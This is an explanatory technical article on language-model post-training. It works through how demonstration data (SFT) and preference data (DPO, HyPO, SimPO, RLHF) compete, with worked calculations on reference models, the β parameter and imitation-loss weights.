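# What decides the winner when imitation and preference signals disagree

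## Demonstrations, preferences and the ways they can disagree

A large language model first learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, in a phase called post-training. This phase relies largely on two kinds of data. *Demonstrations* are example answers to prompts, which the model learns to reproduce. *Preferences* are judgements that one answer is better than another, and training on them makes the model favour the answers judged better. The two often agree, but sometimes the people who write the examples favour one style and the people who rate answers favour another, and the finished model shows some mixture of both. The mixture depends on the model that preference training starts from, the weight on each kind of data, the gradients each produces, the order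 of training, and how far the trainer trusts each source.

The pairing became standard with InstructGPT, a model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of model outputs for 33,000. Recipes have grown since then. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the open Tülu 3 recipe, which trains on about a million demonstrations, then on about a million preference comparisons, and then briefly on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check.

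### Learning by imitation

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ, the numbers from which it computes these probabilities, so as to lower a *loss*, a number that is small when the model does what the trainer wants. The *gradient* ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and a gradient step moves every parameter a little way downhill:

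θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training consists of many such steps, each computed on a small batch of examples.

For demonstrations the loss is the negative log-probability of the example answer:

L_imitation = −log π(demonstration | x)

Training that minimises this *imitation loss* is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). A demonstration that the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, while one it gives probability 1 in 100 adds 4.6. Lambert notes that the loss is the same as in the original training on raw text, except that the trainer masks out the prompt so that only the answer counts.

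If one prompt has several different demonstrations, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so SFT copies the whole spread of answers rather than picking out the best. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers. SFT also does not use the rejected response, as Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) note in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, so other answers lose probability only because the total must stay at one.

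### Learning from comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two reasons for collecting *preference pairs*, which are two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to pin down in a single correct text. In their example, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the second answer.

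To turn such choices into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r(x, y), its *reward*, and the probability that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can show that one answer is better than another but not whether either is good.

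The older way of using the pairs has two steps. The trainer first fits a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer has made way for a single number, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers with high scores. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

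The *reference model* π_ref is a frozen model, usually the one that came out of SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the current model is from the reference, as the average of log π − log π_ref over the current model's answers. A larger value of the constant β keeps the model closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues say this constraint is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The constraint also keeps the answers from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones.

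Their own method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), dispenses with the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, which ties each answer's reward to its probability under the trained model relative to the reference, and this lets them write the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of the language model itself. Call the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer the *margin*, Δ for the model in training and Δ_ref for the reference. Then

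L_DPO = −log σ(β (Δ − Δ_ref))

At the start of training, the two margins are equal and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model's margin rises above the reference's. Below, *preference loss* means DPO or any other loss that rewards a model for favouring chosen over rejected answers, with or without a separate reward model.

### Three kinds of disagreement

The simplest conflict is over a single prompt, where the demonstrations show one answer and raters prefer another. In the example used throughout, a prompt has two possible answers, a formal one (F) and a short one (S). F makes up 90% of the demonstrations and S the other 10%, but 75% of raters who see both prefer S. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward of S therefore exceeds that of F by log 3, about 1.10. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*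 that the vast majority of real preference datasets record only one rater's choice or the aggregate verdict, so they don't show whether 75% or 99% of raters would have agreed.

Conflicts between demonstrations and preferences are easy to find. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of preference training on Reddit posts, people preferred the preference-trained models' summaries to the human-written reference summaries that ordinary summarisers learn to imitate. A model that imitated those references perfectly would have written summaries the raters liked less.

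A second kind of disagreement can arise without a demonstration for the prompt. The demonstration-trained model assigns some probability to every answer, so it may favor the rejected answer in a preference pair before it has seen that pair. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the reference model pessimistic on such a pair, which we call a *pessimistic pair*. They measured Δ_ref for three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large dataset labeled by GPT-4. Stronger versions were pessimistic less often, but even one that had already been through a round of preference training was pessimistic on about 45% of the pairs.

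That figure probably overstates the conflict of taste. Chosen answers tend to be longer, and a longer answer has a lower total probability because more factors enter the product. Imitation also does little to correct the ranking. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the chosen answers alone, the share of correctly ranked pairs hardly rose. This is unsurprising, since that training includes no comparison between chosen and rejected answers. In the F/S example, the first kind of disagreement leads to the second. If SFT reproduces the demonstrations' frequencies exactly, the reference margin for S over F is log(0.10/0.90), or −2.20, and the pair is pessimistic.

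The remaining kind of disagreement does not require a shared prompt, though it can arise on one. One dataset may teach formal letters and the other safe medical advice, but both change the same parameters. A small gradient step of size η that lowers loss A changes loss B by about −η ∇A·∇B. If the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is negative, the step raises B. This is called *gradient conflict*. Ouyang and colleagues saw interference of this general sort when preference training on customers' prompts made InstructGPT worse at reading-comprehension tests and at translating French into English. They called this decline an "alignment tax", and greatly reduced it by continuing to train on the original web text during the preference stage. Their remedy has the same form as adding an imitation loss, multiplied by an *imitation weight* w, to a preference loss, although the model was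 imitating web text rather than demonstrations.

The three cases call for different remedies. When the datasets share no prompts, they don't rule out a model that satisfies both, and the difficulty is in training one. A pessimistic pair on a prompt without demonstrations is an unhelpful starting point, but enough preference training can in principle overcome it. For F and S, no single set of probabilities is both 90% formal and in line with the raters, so something in the training has to determine the outcome.

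### What counts as winning

Suppose preference training has raised the share of the time the example model writes S from 10% to 40%. At least four measures are in use for judging whether the raters have won, and they lead to different conclusions.

- *Loss.* The imitation loss has risen from its minimum of 0.33 to 0.55, so the demonstrations have lost ground.
- *Ranking accuracy*, the share of preference pairs on which the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. On this pair it was 0 and still is, because F remains likelier than S.
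- *Win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a baseline. If the raters compare the new model with the old one, and identical answers count as half a win each, the new model wins 57.5% of the time.
- *What the model writes when sampled.* Here that is S in four answers out of ten. Software that always takes the likeliest answer, however, returns F every time, as it did before.

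The same disagreements occur in real training runs. A model can have a low DPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly, because the loss measures change relative to the reference model. Yuan and colleagues give an example with β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a current margin of −1. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13, yet the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on human comparisons published by Anthropic. At the lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. Four released chat models that they tested on another dataset ranked only 40 to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53 to 54% after a correction for length.

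The ranking accuracy of those chat models doesn't show that they learned nothing from preferences, because it measures how a model ranks two fixed texts, often ones it would never write, whereas users see what it does write. Early in the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the parameters moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Imitation loss can also mislead. In the SFT stage of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes through the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations worsened after the first pass, but human ratings kept improving with further passes.

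Win rate also has problems, because it depends on the judge and on how the model's answers are generated. *MixDPO* (2026) therefore reports the margin alongside it, which is calculated directly from the model's probabilities and is the same on every run. An experiment by Tsoi and Dönmez, with a reward model as the judge, shows how much the generation method can matter. Their models trained on UltraFeedback wrote long, repetitive answers, with some models averaging nearly 970 words. Blocking repetition during generation, without changing the parameters, raised the scores by 0.10 to 0.15. For comparison, training raised the helpfulness score by about 0.08 in one of the better runs on their other dataset.

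### Rewards from automatic checks

Some prompts don't need a rater, because a program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. The result is called a *verifiable reward*. The training objective in *Sparsity Curse* (2026) is the same as above, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, except that a checker replaces the reward model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write a single objective of this form for most post-training, whatever the source of the reward. Developers also combine the two sources. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, mixed checks on reasoning problems with preference-based reward models.

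Human preferences and checkers pose different statistical difficulties, though. Liu and colleagues write that with human preferences, the trainer must estimate a hidden reward from noisy judgments by raters who disagree. A checker typically returns 1 or 0 with little noise, but on hard problems the 1s may be rare, and the model can't learn from a correct answer until it happens to produce one. A checker also measures a narrow quality and leaves out tone, style and most of what people mean by helpfulness.

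That narrowness limits what experiments with checkers can show about preferences, and much of the recent work on combining imitation with reinforcement learning uses checkers. When a demonstration has a wrong final answer, it conflicts with the checker, and the checker is nearly always right. But if F and S are both correct, they earn the same reward, so the checker does not favour the short answer that three raters in four would choose.

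## Preference training that starts from a demonstration-trained model

Preference training usually starts from a model trained on demonstrations, and its objective penalises movement away from that model. The demonstrations therefore still influence the result after imitation training ends. For an ideal learner, a short calculation gives the exact size of this influence.

### The ideal outcome

Take a single prompt and write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y. The trainer wants to maximise

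Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

while the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for maximising under a constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into one constant, gives

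π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The ideal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. An answer with zero probability under the reference model therefore also has zero probability under the ideal model, however high its reward.

Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes the constant. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two rewards is ln(q/(1−q)), where q is the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. Chen and colleagues therefore write the ideal odds as

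π*(chosen) / π*(rejected) = π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) × (q/(1−q))^(1/β)

They prove this both for reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model and for DPO, provided that the DPO data contain the raters' votes in their true proportions. In logarithms, the ideal margin is Δ_ref + ln(q/(1−q))/β. When the reference gives the rejected answer the higher probability, Δ_ref is negative, and the preference wins only if

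ln(q/(1−q)) / β > −Δ_ref

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the same condition.

In the F/S example, the reference odds of the short answer against the formal one are 1 to 9, and three in four raters prefer the short one, so q/(1−q) is 3. The break-even β is therefore ln 3 / ln 9 = 0.5.

| β | Factor from the raters, 3^(1/β) | Ideal odds, S to F | Share of S |
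|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.19 to 1 | 16% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1/3 | 27 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 6,561 to 1 | 99.98% |

At β = 1, the demonstrations and votes combine as in Bayes' rule, with the demonstrations as prior odds and the votes as evidence. More than 90% of raters would have to prefer S for it to overtake F. At β = 0.1, a majority of about 55.5% is enough. At β = 1/3, the trained model happens to favor S over F at the raters' own rate of 75%, but this holds only for this reference model and this vote, and nothing in the objective favors that value of β.

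If a verifiable reward gives F and S the same score, their odds stay at 9 to 1 for every β. The model therefore still follows the demonstrations on anything the checker does not score.

### Long answers

The reference margin in the two-answer example is only −2.2, which is easy for the raters' preference to overcome. Real answers contain hundreds of tokens, and small differences in log-probability add up. These differences are measured in *nats*, the unit of the natural logarithm, and one nat is a factor of 2.7 in probability. Suppose the reference scores a long chosen answer 50 nats below the rejected one, and 75% of raters again prefer the chosen answer. At β = 0.1, the raters' preference adds 1.10/0.1, or 11 nats, which leaves the chosen answer 39 nats behind. β would have to fall to about 0.022 for the two answers to be equally likely.

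Gaps of this size are common. Yang and colleagues measured the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs derived from UltraFeedback and found a standard deviation of 46.7 nats. Chen and colleagues list pairs from Anthropic's human comparisons with gaps above 400 nats. In one of them, a user who has been asking about VPN services says they will check a review site. The chosen reply is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." Pythia 2.8B assigns the chosen reply a log-probability 458 nats lower than the rejected one.

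Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of their pairs fail the condition for a flip at β = 0.1, which is probably somewhat too high. Their average contribution from the reward is only 0.20 nats, which at β = 0.1 means a reward gap of 0.02. With that gap, raters under the Bradley-Terry model would choose the better answer only 50.5% of the time, so the paper's reward scores were probably on a different scale. If every pair instead had the reward gap of the F/S example, and the reference margins followed a bell curve centred at zero, about 41% of pairs would fail the condition. The reference margins vary so much that any plausible reward leaves many pairs unflipped at this β.

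The demonstrations don't necessarily determine the style on all those pairs, because the choice between two styles depends on the reference odds between groups of answers, which may be as moderate as the 9 to 1 in the example. The formula for the odds also holds for groups. If all detailed answers to a prompt have one reward and all curt answers another, summing the probabilities within each group gives the same equation for the two totals. A model can give one particular paragraph a log-probability 458 nats below that of "You're welcome." and still write a paragraph half of the time, because there are vastly more possible paragraphs.

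A trainer could also make β tiny, which would settle nearly every disagreement in the reward's favor. But the factor exp(r/β) magnifies mistakes in the reward too. If a reward model overrates an answer by 0.1, the answer's odds rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by a factor of about 94 at β = 0.022. A tiny β may also reduce variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a verifiable reward that is 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest. In the ideal result, the valid answers keep their relative probabilities. A real network cannot match that ideal exactly, and at small β the objective then ranks a model that nearly always repeats one valid answer above a more varied model that makes occasional mistakes. This prediction is qualitative and concerns checkers, but the pressure towards repetition comes from the small β and would apply to a learned reward as well.

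### Why trained models flip so few rankings

So far the learner has been ideal. Chen and colleagues also ask how far the DPO loss on a pair must fall before the ranking changes. The ranking changes when Δ reaches zero, so the model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

L_DPO ≤ −log σ(−β Δ_ref)

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. At β = 0.1, the F/S pair flips when its loss reaches 0.589, which takes little training. The pair with the 50-nat gap doesn't flip until its loss falls to about 0.007. An ideal model that has learned the 75% vote has a loss of 0.29 on each vote for the chosen answer, and lowering that loss further would worsen its overall fit to the votes.

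Most datasets record a single verdict per pair, which changes DPO's target because a larger margin then always lowers the loss. The loss has no finite optimum, and unlimited training on one such pair alone would flip it at any β. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning optimize fundamentally different objectives wherever the flip condition fails. But the one-sided label seems to explain the difference better than the reference model does. It makes the optimum infinite even on pairs that the reference already ranks correctly, and with votes in their true proportions the two methods agree on every pair.

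With one-sided labels, whether a ranking flips depends on how soon training stops, and in practice it stops early. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for 16 open models on samples from six preference datasets. On most of these datasets the models scored below 60%, with or without preference training. The exception was a synthetic dataset on which some models reached about 95% after a correction for length, but preference training contributed little to this. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, scored 94.3% on it before DPO and 95.1% after. The same model's score rose from 49.5% to 50.9% on Anthropic's comparisons and fell from 43.9% to 42.5% on a dataset of Reddit answers. On UltraFeedback, which the Zephyr recipe uses for preference training, Chen and colleagues required the model to put four answers in exactly the right order. Its score rose from 2.7% to 3.5%, while random ordering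 would have scored 4.2%.

They then compared four chat models with the ideal given by the formula, using a dataset with several votes for each pair. The models fell short by 19 to 59 percentage points, but the size of this gap is doubtful. The researchers did not know every model's β, so they tried values from 0.01 to 10, and replaced unanimous votes with odds of about 1,000 to 1. At β = 10, such a vote shifts the ideal log-odds between two answers by only 0.7 nats. Zephyr ranked 41.5% of the pairs correctly before DPO, yet its lowest reported ideal accuracy, which should be the one for β = 10, is 90%. For that to be right, almost half of all pairs must have been within 0.7 nats of a tie before DPO, which is hard to believe for whole answers.

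Their training runs are better evidence. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's human comparisons, using three random seeds for each model. The loss fell steadily, but mostly because margins widened on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Rankings improved substantially only once the model was overfitting, long after the loss on held-out pairs had begun to rise. The pairs that the model kept ranking incorrectly tended to be long. On the VPN pair, the average loss at Pythia's best checkpoints was 3.05, well above the starting value of 0.693, so training on the other pairs had pushed the model further toward the wrong response.

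### The fading gradient

A large gap means that the margin has far to travel. The form of the DPO gradient also slows it down on the way:

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)) ∇Δ

The factor σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)) is the pair's weight in the update. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, it equals 1/2 for every pair at the start and falls continuously as the margin grows relative to the reference. The weight depends on how much the model has improved, not on whether it ranks the pair correctly, so it can shrink before the ranking is correct. Yuan and colleagues call this *premature satisfaction*. In their example, a pair's loss has dropped to 0.13 and its weight to 0.12, but the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

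How much this matters depends on the product of β and the gap. When the two answers become equally likely, the weight is σ(βΔ_ref). For F and S, that is 0.10 at β = 1 but 0.45 at β = 0.1, where the fading is barely noticeable. For the 50-nat pair, it is 0.007 at β = 0.1 and 0.38 at β = 0.01. If updates of equal weight always moved the margin by the same amount, DPO would need about 25 times as many steps to flip the 50-nat pair at β = 0.1 as a loss with weight σ(−βΔ), which depends only on the model's own margin. At β = 0.01, it would need only about 1.3 times as many.

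The fading also serves a purpose, because it keeps the DPO model near the reference. Suppose β = 1 and the votes for F and S are in their true proportions. When the share of S reaches 25%, each vote for S has a weight of 0.25 and each vote for F a weight of 0.75. There are three times as many votes for S, so the two pulls cancel and training stops at the ideal result. F still has the larger share, but the trainer chose this compromise by setting β = 1. Whether it is a good one depends on how much the reference deserves to be trusted.

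Yang and colleagues tested what happens when the reference model is unreliable. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the *rejected* answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of their data, used the result as the reference, and ran DPO on the remaining pairs with correct labels. The damaged references were pessimistic on 53%, 57% and 60% of pairs, respectively. During DPO, the share of pairs that had improved on the reference but were still wrong rose quickly and then fell slowly, and many margins stayed just below zero.

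The paper also compares DPO with its own loss, *constrained preference optimization*, which requires an additional margin on each pair. The comparison uses AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to 805 prompts against those of GPT-4 Turbo. With a correction for length, DPO scored between 15% and 17% across the three damaged references, and the new loss scored between 24% and 28%. With the undamaged reference and an older judge, the scores were much closer, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for the new loss. The extra margin therefore seems to help mainly when the reference is bad. The preference labels came from a reward model, not people.

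### Ignoring the reference where it disagrees

Yuan and colleagues propose a smaller repair called HyPO (Hybrid-DPO). It replaces Δ_ref in the DPO loss with max(0, Δ_ref):

L_HyPO = −log σ(β(Δ − max(0, Δ_ref)))

When the reference ranks the pair correctly, this method is ordinary DPO. When the reference is pessimistic, meaning it ranks the rejected answer higher, the reference term becomes zero, and the pair's weight stays above one half until the model gives the chosen answer as much probability as the rejected one. Some such change seems necessary to correct rankings, because even the strongest reference that Yuan and colleagues measured was pessimistic on about 45% of pairs.

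In the F/S example at β = 1, with the votes in their true proportions, the clipped loss balances at a 68% share for S, compared with 25% under DPO. Removing the reference from the loss gives 75%, which matches the raters' votes. The clip therefore removes most of the demonstrations' influence on this pair. A little remains because votes for F are still measured relative to a reference that favors F.

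The cleanest test compared DPO and plain HyPO using the same SFT-trained Llama-3-8B starting model, GPT-4-labeled UltraFeedback data, and settings. Final ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% for DPO and 60.4% for HyPO. When a judge compared the two models' answers directly, HyPO won 55.9% of the time, coincidentally the same figure as DPO's ranking accuracy. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 24.3% for DPO and 28.8% for HyPO. Adding an imitation loss to DPO raised its win rate to only 26.1%, even at the best weight tried.

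These gains are surprisingly large for the mechanism, because the comparison used β = 0.01, at which DPO's fading is mild. A pessimistic pair with a 50-nat gap starts with a weight of 0.62 under HyPO and 0.50 under DPO. This moderate shift of weight towards pessimistic pairs may be enough when they make up nearly half the data, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of avoiding premature satisfaction.

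The headline result, an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO across several models and benchmarks, is for a fuller version of HyPO that also uses a reference that has already been through preference training and requires the chosen answer to lead by an extra margin. When Yuan and colleagues removed both additions, roughly half of the advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 remained. Yang and colleagues found a weaker result for the same kind of clipping on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a win rate of 23.9% against 34.0% for their own loss. For the judge used in that comparison, they report DPO scores only with the damaged references, so their test cannot show whether clipping the undamaged reference was better than using it unclipped.

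Disagreement between the reference model and a label suggests that one of them is wrong, and HyPO's clip always favors the label. This is harmful when the label is the one that is wrong. Suppose the reference gives 90% probability to a correct answer and 10% to an incorrect one, but a rater marks the incorrect one as chosen. At β = 1, DPO begins with a weight of 0.5 on this pair, while HyPO begins with 0.9. The wrong label gets almost twice the weight because the reference disagrees with it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify noise in such cases.

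### Losses without a reference model

Other methods drop the reference from every pair. The best known is SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, whose loss is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) log π(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) log π(rejected) − γ )

where |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths of the answers in tokens, and γ is a target by which the chosen answer should lead. The loss compares average log-probabilities per token, so a long answer no longer suffers merely for being long. Because the score contains no reference, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) observes, ranking two answers by it gives the same order as ranking them by their likelihood per token during generation. DPO often lacks this property. After DPO, Meng and colleagues found, only about half of the *training* pairs had the chosen answer ahead on this measure.

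Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on four Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models, using preference labels from GPT-4 or from a model trained to rank answers. SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all four comparisons. For example, it scored 21.5% against 15.1% on a Mistral model and 44.7% against 40.3% on a Llama model. The gain depended on SimPO's division by length and its target γ as well as on removing the reference. On the same Mistral model, SimPO without the division by length scored 11.9%, below DPO, and produced long, repetitive text. Without γ it scored 16.8%. DPO's reference term partly corrects for length, since a long answer has a low probability under both the trained model and the reference model. A loss without the reference has to correct for length in some other way.

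Training with a loss that has no reference model does not entirely remove the demonstrations' influence, because it still starts from the demonstration-trained model. Meng and colleagues trained with SimPO using a small learning rate and varied data, and the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly low although the loss did not penalise it. They caution that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate, since the loss has no explicit term to prevent this. Several other reference-free losses include such a term, in the form of an imitation loss on the chosen answer.

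Their experiments with β also suggest that the best setting for how closely DPO keeps a model to its reference varies between models. With a Mistral model that had learned only from an open dataset of demonstrations, a smaller β, which lets the model move further from the reference, could improve DPO's win rate. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had been through Meta's own post-training, a β as large as 10 did better in some settings. The researchers suspect that staying close to the reference is of little use when the reference is weak.

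### Whether a wrong ranking matters

A model can win more comparisons without correcting any of its rankings, as in the F/S example, where S rises from 10% to 40%. Llama-3-8B trained with DPO followed this pattern. Its answers beat the SFT model's in direct comparison, but after training it ranked only 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly.

Training harder to rank answers correctly can even make the model's own answers worse. As Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target γ, ranking accuracy (the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher) kept rising, while the win rate rose and then fell. Chen and colleagues varied the influence of the reference by multiplying Δ_ref in the DPO loss by a number between 0 and 2. Accuracy and win rate moved together when the reference term was strong, but when it was weak they diverged as the parameters moved further from their starting point.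 They guess that widening the margins too far damages the model's general ability to write, which it acquired mostly in its original training on raw text. HyPO improved both measures, so the two are not always opposed, but high ranking accuracy is a poor goal in itself.

A wrong ranking should still cause concern in two situations. The first is when developers use a model's probabilities to judge answers, whether its own or another model's. Chen and colleagues worry that this would create feedback loops, with each round of training inheriting the ranking errors of the round before. The second is when the rejected answer is short and likely enough that the model will produce it. A refusal, a stock phrase or a common misconception may have a probability of 30% or 60%, and if it stays more likely than the chosen answer, users will keep seeing it. The order hardly matters for two 300-word essays,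 because the model would never write either of them again word for word.

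## What the weight on each loss does when the two are added

The reference model is not the only way for demonstrations to influence preference training. A trainer can also keep imitating while the preference loss is at work, by minimising a weighted sum:

L = L_preference + w × L_imitation

A larger imitation weight w gives the imitated text more influence. For an idealised prompt with two answers, a short calculation gives the size of this effect for any w, but in a real training run w is hard to interpret without knowing β, how the code counts tokens, the mix of data in each batch and, above all, which text is imitated.

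### Where two answers balance

In the F/S example, the model has a single free quantity, the log-odds z of the short answer S. Its share of S is σ(z), and the reference model, at 10%, has z = −ln 9. Since 10% of the demonstrations are short, the average imitation loss is −0.1 log σ(z) − 0.9 log σ(−z). Its slope is

σ(z) − 0.1

which is zero when the model writes S exactly 10% of the time. If DPO sees the raters' votes in their true proportions, three for S to one for F, the slope of its loss is

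β (σ(β(z + ln 9)) − 0.75)

Training on the sum settles where the pull towards F equals the pull towards S:

w (σ(z) − 0.1) = β (0.75 − σ(β(z + ln 9)))

At β = 0.1 and w = 1, the model settles at 12% S, up from 10%. At the start, σ(β(z + ln 9)) is one half, so DPO's pull toward S is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The imitation loss cancels that pull once S has gained about 2.5 percentage points. With w = 0.03, S reaches 69%. The two answers are equally likely at w ≈ 0.049.

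Reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model gives different results at the same weights. The slope of its loss is −σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(ln 3 − β(z + ln 9)), where ln 3 is the reward of S minus the reward of F.

| w, at β = 0.1 | Share of S with DPO | Share of S with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.03 | 69% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 53% |
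| 1 | 12% | 30% |

Without an imitation loss, DPO and reinforcement learning reach the same policy. But DPO multiplies its whole gradient by β, while the reward term in the reinforcement learning gradient is not scaled down, so offsetting it takes a larger imitation weight. S and F tie at w ≈ 0.55 under reinforcement learning, about eleven times the weight at which they tie under DPO.

In DPO, β both sets how far the model may end up from the reference and scales the gradient. When there is no imitation loss, only the distance affects the final result, so a smaller β favours S. At w = 1 the scaling matters more, and reducing β from 1 to 0.1 lowers the share of S from 18% to 12%. Reducing β to favour the raters' preference, without changing w, can therefore have the opposite effect. In this example, once w exceeds about 0.073, no value of β lets S overtake F.

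The result also depends on how the data record the votes. With one-sided labels, DPO alone has no finite optimum, but any positive w creates one. At w = 1, that optimum is 15% S. The tie moves from w ≈ 0.049 to about 0.11.

These figures are illustrations. A real model spreads its probability over countless answers, all of which depend on the same parameters, and developers usually stop training long before the model reaches a balance between the two losses.

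### From the written weight to the real one

Most published recipes apply the imitation loss to the chosen answers of the preference pairs. Both losses then raise the log-probability of the same text, so the ratio of their coefficients on it reasonably measures their relative strength. We call this ratio, imitation over preference, the *real weight*. DPO's coefficient is β times the pair's weight in the update, and that weight starts at 1/2. With β = 0.1 and w = 1, the starting coefficients are 0.05 for DPO and 1 for imitation, so the real weight is 20. The value of the DPO loss doesn't show this imbalance, because it starts at 0.693 for every β.

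That calculation assumes that both losses sum log-probabilities over the whole answer. Many programs instead average the imitation loss over the tokens, which divides its coefficient by the length of the answer. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on games such as twenty questions and Wordle. They used successful games as chosen examples and failed or much slower ones as rejected, so the preferences came from task results rather than raters. They gave the imitation loss a weight of 1.0, but averaged it over tokens while summing the DPO loss. If β is 0.1 and a game runs to 1,000 tokens, DPO's coefficient is 0.05 and the imitation loss's is 0.001, so the real weight is 0.02.

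Even losses with the same name can be defined differently. *Mixed preference optimization* adds an imitation term to DPO for models that handle images as well as text. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) divides that term by the answer's length. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) doesn't, to keep the term's magnitude consistent with the DPO term's. The two terms are then in the same units, but with a coefficient of 1 and β = 0.1, the imitation term would initially push up the chosen answer's log-probability 20 times as strongly as DPO does.

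The preference loss can also be averaged over tokens, but its β is then not directly comparable to the β of a summed loss. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses β = 0.5 for a DPO loss that sums over the answer's tokens, while *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses β = 5 for one that averages over them. The second β is ten times larger, but on a 300-token answer it gives each token a coefficient 30 times smaller.

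The way the trainer mixes the data can also affect the balance between the losses, which the coefficients don't show. In the DPO recipe of *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), half of the small batches that make up each update remain plain SFT, so imitation has a large share of the training before any coefficient is applied. But more data doesn't always mean more weight. Ouyang and colleagues varied the amount of web text in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning while keeping its coefficient constant. With four web examples for every answer the model generated in training, the loss on web text often rose during training. They settled on eight, which doubled the training time, and preliminary runs with 32 earned better human ratings. They explain that more examples give a less noisy estimate of the gradient. More data doesn't make the gradient larger on average when the code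 averages each loss over its own examples, but when it averages over one mixed batch, the larger dataset also contributes more to the gradient.

Some authors put the coefficient on the preference loss instead. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) describes a sum of the form SFT + λ × DPO, with λ far below 1. Dividing the sum by λ doesn't move its minimum, so this is the same as weighting the SFT loss by w = 1/λ, which is far above 1.

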